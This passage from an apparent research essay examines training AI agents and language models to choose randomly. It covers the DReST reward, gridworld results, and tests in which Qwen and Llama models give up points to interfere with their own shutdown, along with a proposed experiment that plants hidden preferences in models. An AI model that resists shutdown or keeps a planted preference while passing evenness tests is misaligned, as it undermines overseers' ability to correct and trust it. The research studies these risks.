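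Random ordering is a clear case. If a teacher gives a model the names of five students and asks for a random speaking order, each of the 120 possible orders should be equally likely, since any bias would be unfair to somebody. Alphabetical order should come up once in 120 requests on average, even if it looks suspicious to the teacher.

For names, a uniform distribution is often a poor target. A novelist naming ordinary villagers would probably want common names to appear more often than rare ones, as they do in a real village. Choosing evenly from a long list would give most of the villagers rare names. A better target might be the name frequencies in birth records from the country and decade in which the characters were born.

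The best example for an explanation is often the most typical one. A child who asks what a bird is will learn more from a robin than from a kiwi. Programmers usually call a loop counter i, and a model that picked a random letter would make its code harder to read. The right essay topic depends on the reader, and when two topics suit the average reader equally well, one may suit a particular reader much better than the other.

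Indifference also depends on whose interests count. Someone who wants a sandwich may not care which of two equally good cafés a model recommends, but the cafés' owners care a great deal if the model has a million users and always names the same one. Recommending both equally often is worthwhile here because of its effect on the cafés.

### Rewarding random choices about shutdown

Some research on the shutdown problem already uses training in random choice to change what an agent would do elsewhere. The shutdown problem is the difficulty of building capable AI agents that won't resist being turned off. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, where a trajectory is everything an agent does until it shuts down. The agent should prefer doing a task well to doing it badly in the same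 amount of time, but have no preference about how long it runs.

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, introduced a reward for this, the Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST). The agent plays the same small game many times in a row without being able to tell the rounds apart. In round i, collecting a coin of value c earns

λ^(N − (i−1)/k) · c/m

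N is the number of earlier rounds in which the agent chose the same length, and k is the number of lengths available. The constant λ lies between 0 and 1, and m is the most the agent could collect in a trajectory of that length.

Suppose there are two lengths, λ is 0.9, and the agent has chosen the long one three times and the short one once. If it chooses the long trajectory in the fifth round, the exponent is 3 − 4/2 = 1, so collecting everything available earns 0.9. If it chooses the short one, the exponent is 1 − 4/2 = −1, so collecting everything available earns 1.11. The agent can't alternate on purpose because it can't remember earlier rounds. Thornley and colleagues prove that the best policy is to choose each length with equal probability and then collect as much as possible.

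Neutrality is the entropy, in bits, of the agent's choice of length. With two lengths, an agent scores 1 if it chooses each equally often and 0 if it always chooses the same one. Slightly uneven choices still score close to 1, and a 60 to 40 split scores 0.97. Usefulness is the average share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length it has chosen.

The games were gridworlds, small boards on which an agent moves one square at a time. In the main game, a round ended after four steps unless the agent pressed a button that added four more. The researchers trained ten agents with DReST and ten with an ordinary reward for coins.

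| Training | Neutrality | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 0.20 | 0.94 |
| DReST | 0.99 | 0.90 |

The ordinary agents almost always pressed the button, while the DReST agents pressed it about half the time. Dividing by m matters here because it makes the two lengths equally rewarding. In another gridworld, the researchers left out the division and varied the value of one coin while keeping the other at 1. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 for values from 0.1 to 10, so DReST can produce some randomness even when the options aren't exactly equal.

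Each of these agents learned only one board. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks on many boards and tested them on new ones. On the new boards, DReST agents were 11% or 18% more useful than agents trained with the ordinary reward, depending on the training algorithm. A later LessWrong account of the work, also called *Towards shutdownable agents*, gives the DReST agents' neutrality on the new boards as about 0.75.

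The same account covers two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each training prompt described four options: a good and a bad short trajectory, and a good and a bad long one. The researchers trained the models on 40 kinds of task and tested them on others. Qwen's probability of choosing a long trajectory fell from 99.5% to 48.7%, and its neutrality rose from 0.009 to 0.998. Llama's neutrality rose from 0.709 to 0.999. Both models almost always avoided the bad options.

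### From random choices to costly ones

The researchers then measured whether the models would give up points to influence when they shut down. In an invented case resembling the prompts, a model that does nothing has a 50% chance of an early shutdown with a score of 10 and a 50% chance of a late one with a score of 20. If it interferes, the chance of a late shutdown rises to 90%, but it loses one point either way. Interfering raises the expected score from 15 to 18. A model that never gives up points to change its running time would still refuse, because interfering lowers its score for each possible shutdown time.

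| | Qwen, before | Qwen, after | Llama, before | Llama, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of interfering | 62.0% | 29.7% | 41.8% | 22.7% |
| Prompts on which interfering was the likeliest choice | 59.4% | 0.6% | 53.0% | 0% |

This is the best evidence so far for the kind of effect that *Calibrating indifference* aims for. Rewarding random choice in one setting changed a different choice that the researchers had not trained. Qwen's probability of interfering fell well below 50% and Llama's moved further from 50%, so the effect wasn't simply a shift toward even odds.

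A nearly perfect neutrality score also doesn't rule out interference with shutdown, since Qwen scored 0.998 and would still interfere in about three of every ten answers. In controls where interfering improved the score for both lengths, a model with no preference about length should have interfered. Qwen generally favoured doing so, but Llama became reluctant, so it may have partly learned to leave shutdown alone instead of learning not to care about it.

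In the language model experiment, the researchers compared each trained model with the original, not with a copy trained on the same prompts using an ordinary reward, so some of the change could come from the additional training itself. They also read the probabilities of labelled options directly, so the results may not carry over to agents that reason at length or act over many steps.

Unlike the integer task, DReST rewards random choice on the same preference that worried its designers, which is about how long the agent runs. They argue that an agent that turns down a chance to fix its running time when it has nothing to lose should not give something up for that chance. It would make similarly little sense to decide something with a coin and then pay to bias the coin. Thornley and colleagues list the further assumptions this argument needs and call it somewhat speculative. The LessWrong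 proposal has no comparable argument linking how a model chooses integers to whether it prefers owls.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that an agent neutral about length will stop early about half the time, even when it could do far more good with more time. If the long trajectory offers ten coins and the short one offers one, an agent that chooses evenly between them collects 5.5 on average instead of 10. The usefulness measure doesn't capture this loss, since it compares the agent only with others that ran for the same time. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the everyday sense, and Thornley argues that neutral agents can still be useful in practice.

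Training a language model to choose evenly among answers that differ in value would have the same drawback. Random integers don't have this drawback, so they are safe to train on, but for the same reason an even choice among them is no evidence of what the model would do when some answers are better than others.

### Adding a small bonus to one option

An agent that chooses evenly between two options may be indifferent, or it may have what decision theorists call a preferential gap, meaning it doesn't rank the two options at all. Thornley's *The shutdown problem* distinguishes these cases by making one option slightly better. An indifferent agent will then always choose the improved option, while an agent with a gap may keep choosing at random because it still doesn't rank the options.

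In the gridworlds, DReST agents reliably chose a long trajectory with a coin worth 2 over a long one with a coin worth 1. They chose randomly between a short trajectory worth 1 and a long one worth 1. If they were indifferent between those two, they should have preferred the long trajectory worth 2 to the short one worth 1, but they chose randomly there too. That pattern fits a preferential gap rather than indifference. However, Thornley and colleagues trained a separate agent for each board, so no single agent made all of these choices.

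Testers would usually hope to find that a model is indifferent. But if a user asks for any integer from 0 to 99 and would slightly prefer an even one, a helpful model should always return an even integer. A model that still returned odd integers half the time would have learned to randomise regardless of what the user wants. The training by Baldelli and colleagues sometimes had this effect.

A bonus can also help distinguish a habit from a goal. Suppose a model picks owls over dogs in 80% of its stories when the request leaves the animal open, and the examiner then tells it that the readers slightly prefer dogs. If the owls disappear, the model was probably using them only to break a tie. If it keeps choosing owls even as the bonus for dogs grows, it is giving up something else it works for, which is much closer to having a goal. The examiner first has to check that the bonus affects choices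 between two animals the model doesn't favour. Otherwise, the owls might persist only because the model ignores the readers' preferences.

Thornley and colleagues define a preference differently from most of the studies of tilts. On their definition, an agent that picks one option 60% of the time has no preference, since it doesn't choose that option every time. On Wang and colleagues' measure, the same agent has a slight preference, because its choices are 10 percentage points from even. An agent can therefore have no preference under the definition used in the shutdown research and still fail an evenness test.

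The bonus test also works on human raters. If they call two essays equal, a trainer can correct a spelling mistake in one and ask again. Raters who were indifferent should now choose the corrected essay. If they still can't choose, they may have a preferential gap between the essays, or they may have missed the correction. Thornley and colleagues cite economists and philosophers who argue that such gaps are common in people. A tie caused by a gap is a weak reason for tie-equalisation, because people who can't rank two essays may still care which one they get.

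### An experiment that would test the proposal

None of this research has planted a preference in a model, trained it to choose evenly on unrelated tasks, and then checked whether the preference survived. A small team could run this experiment with open-weight models.

1. Start with many copies of one instruction-tuned model. Train half of them to have a known preference, using questions and answers that express it, as Blank and colleagues did with cats. Give the other half the same amount of neutral training.
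2. Vary the preferences. Some copies could favour an animal, others a brand, and some only in a particular context. Their strength should vary too, since a very strong preference might be unusually easy to detect.
3. Divide each half into three groups. Reward the first for choosing integers evenly. Train the second on the same requests, but reward any valid integer equally. Leave the third alone.
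4. Measure evenness on integers, on random choices held out of the training, and on unannounced choices such as the animals in a story.
5. Measure the planted preference separately, with direct questions, choices in both orders and a growing bonus for the alternative.
6. Have someone who doesn't know which copies have a preference run the tests, with the pass marks fixed in advance.

The second group is essential because any further training may weaken a preference. If the preference for owls weakens equally in the first two groups, the evenness training in particular didn't cause it. Comparing the failure rates of copies with and without a planted preference, before any evenness training, would provide measured rates to replace the invented ones in the Bayesian example.

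The main result would be the combination of two measurements in the first group, with the preference compared against the second group.

| Held-out random choices | Planted preference | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Even | Much weaker | Evenness training can remove unrelated preferences |
| Even | Unchanged | The model learned to randomise, and a pass is misleading |
| Uneven | Much weaker | The training helps, but the test misses the improvement |
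| Uneven | Unchanged | The training did not spread beyond integers |

The number of copies needed depends on how well the test works. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing failure rates of 99% and 95% at the usual 5% significance level, the team would need about 280 copies with a preference and 280 without. For rates of 80% and 20%, about a dozen of each would be enough. A pilot with a few dozen copies could therefore detect any effect large enough to make the test practical.

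A planted preference may be easier to remove than one that arose by accident over a long training run. The team could plant some preferences earlier, before instruction tuning, and check whether they last longer. It could also include preferences that already exist, such as the common one for "sweet" over "bitter". Nobody knows what causes these, but the team can easily measure their strength before and after evenness training.
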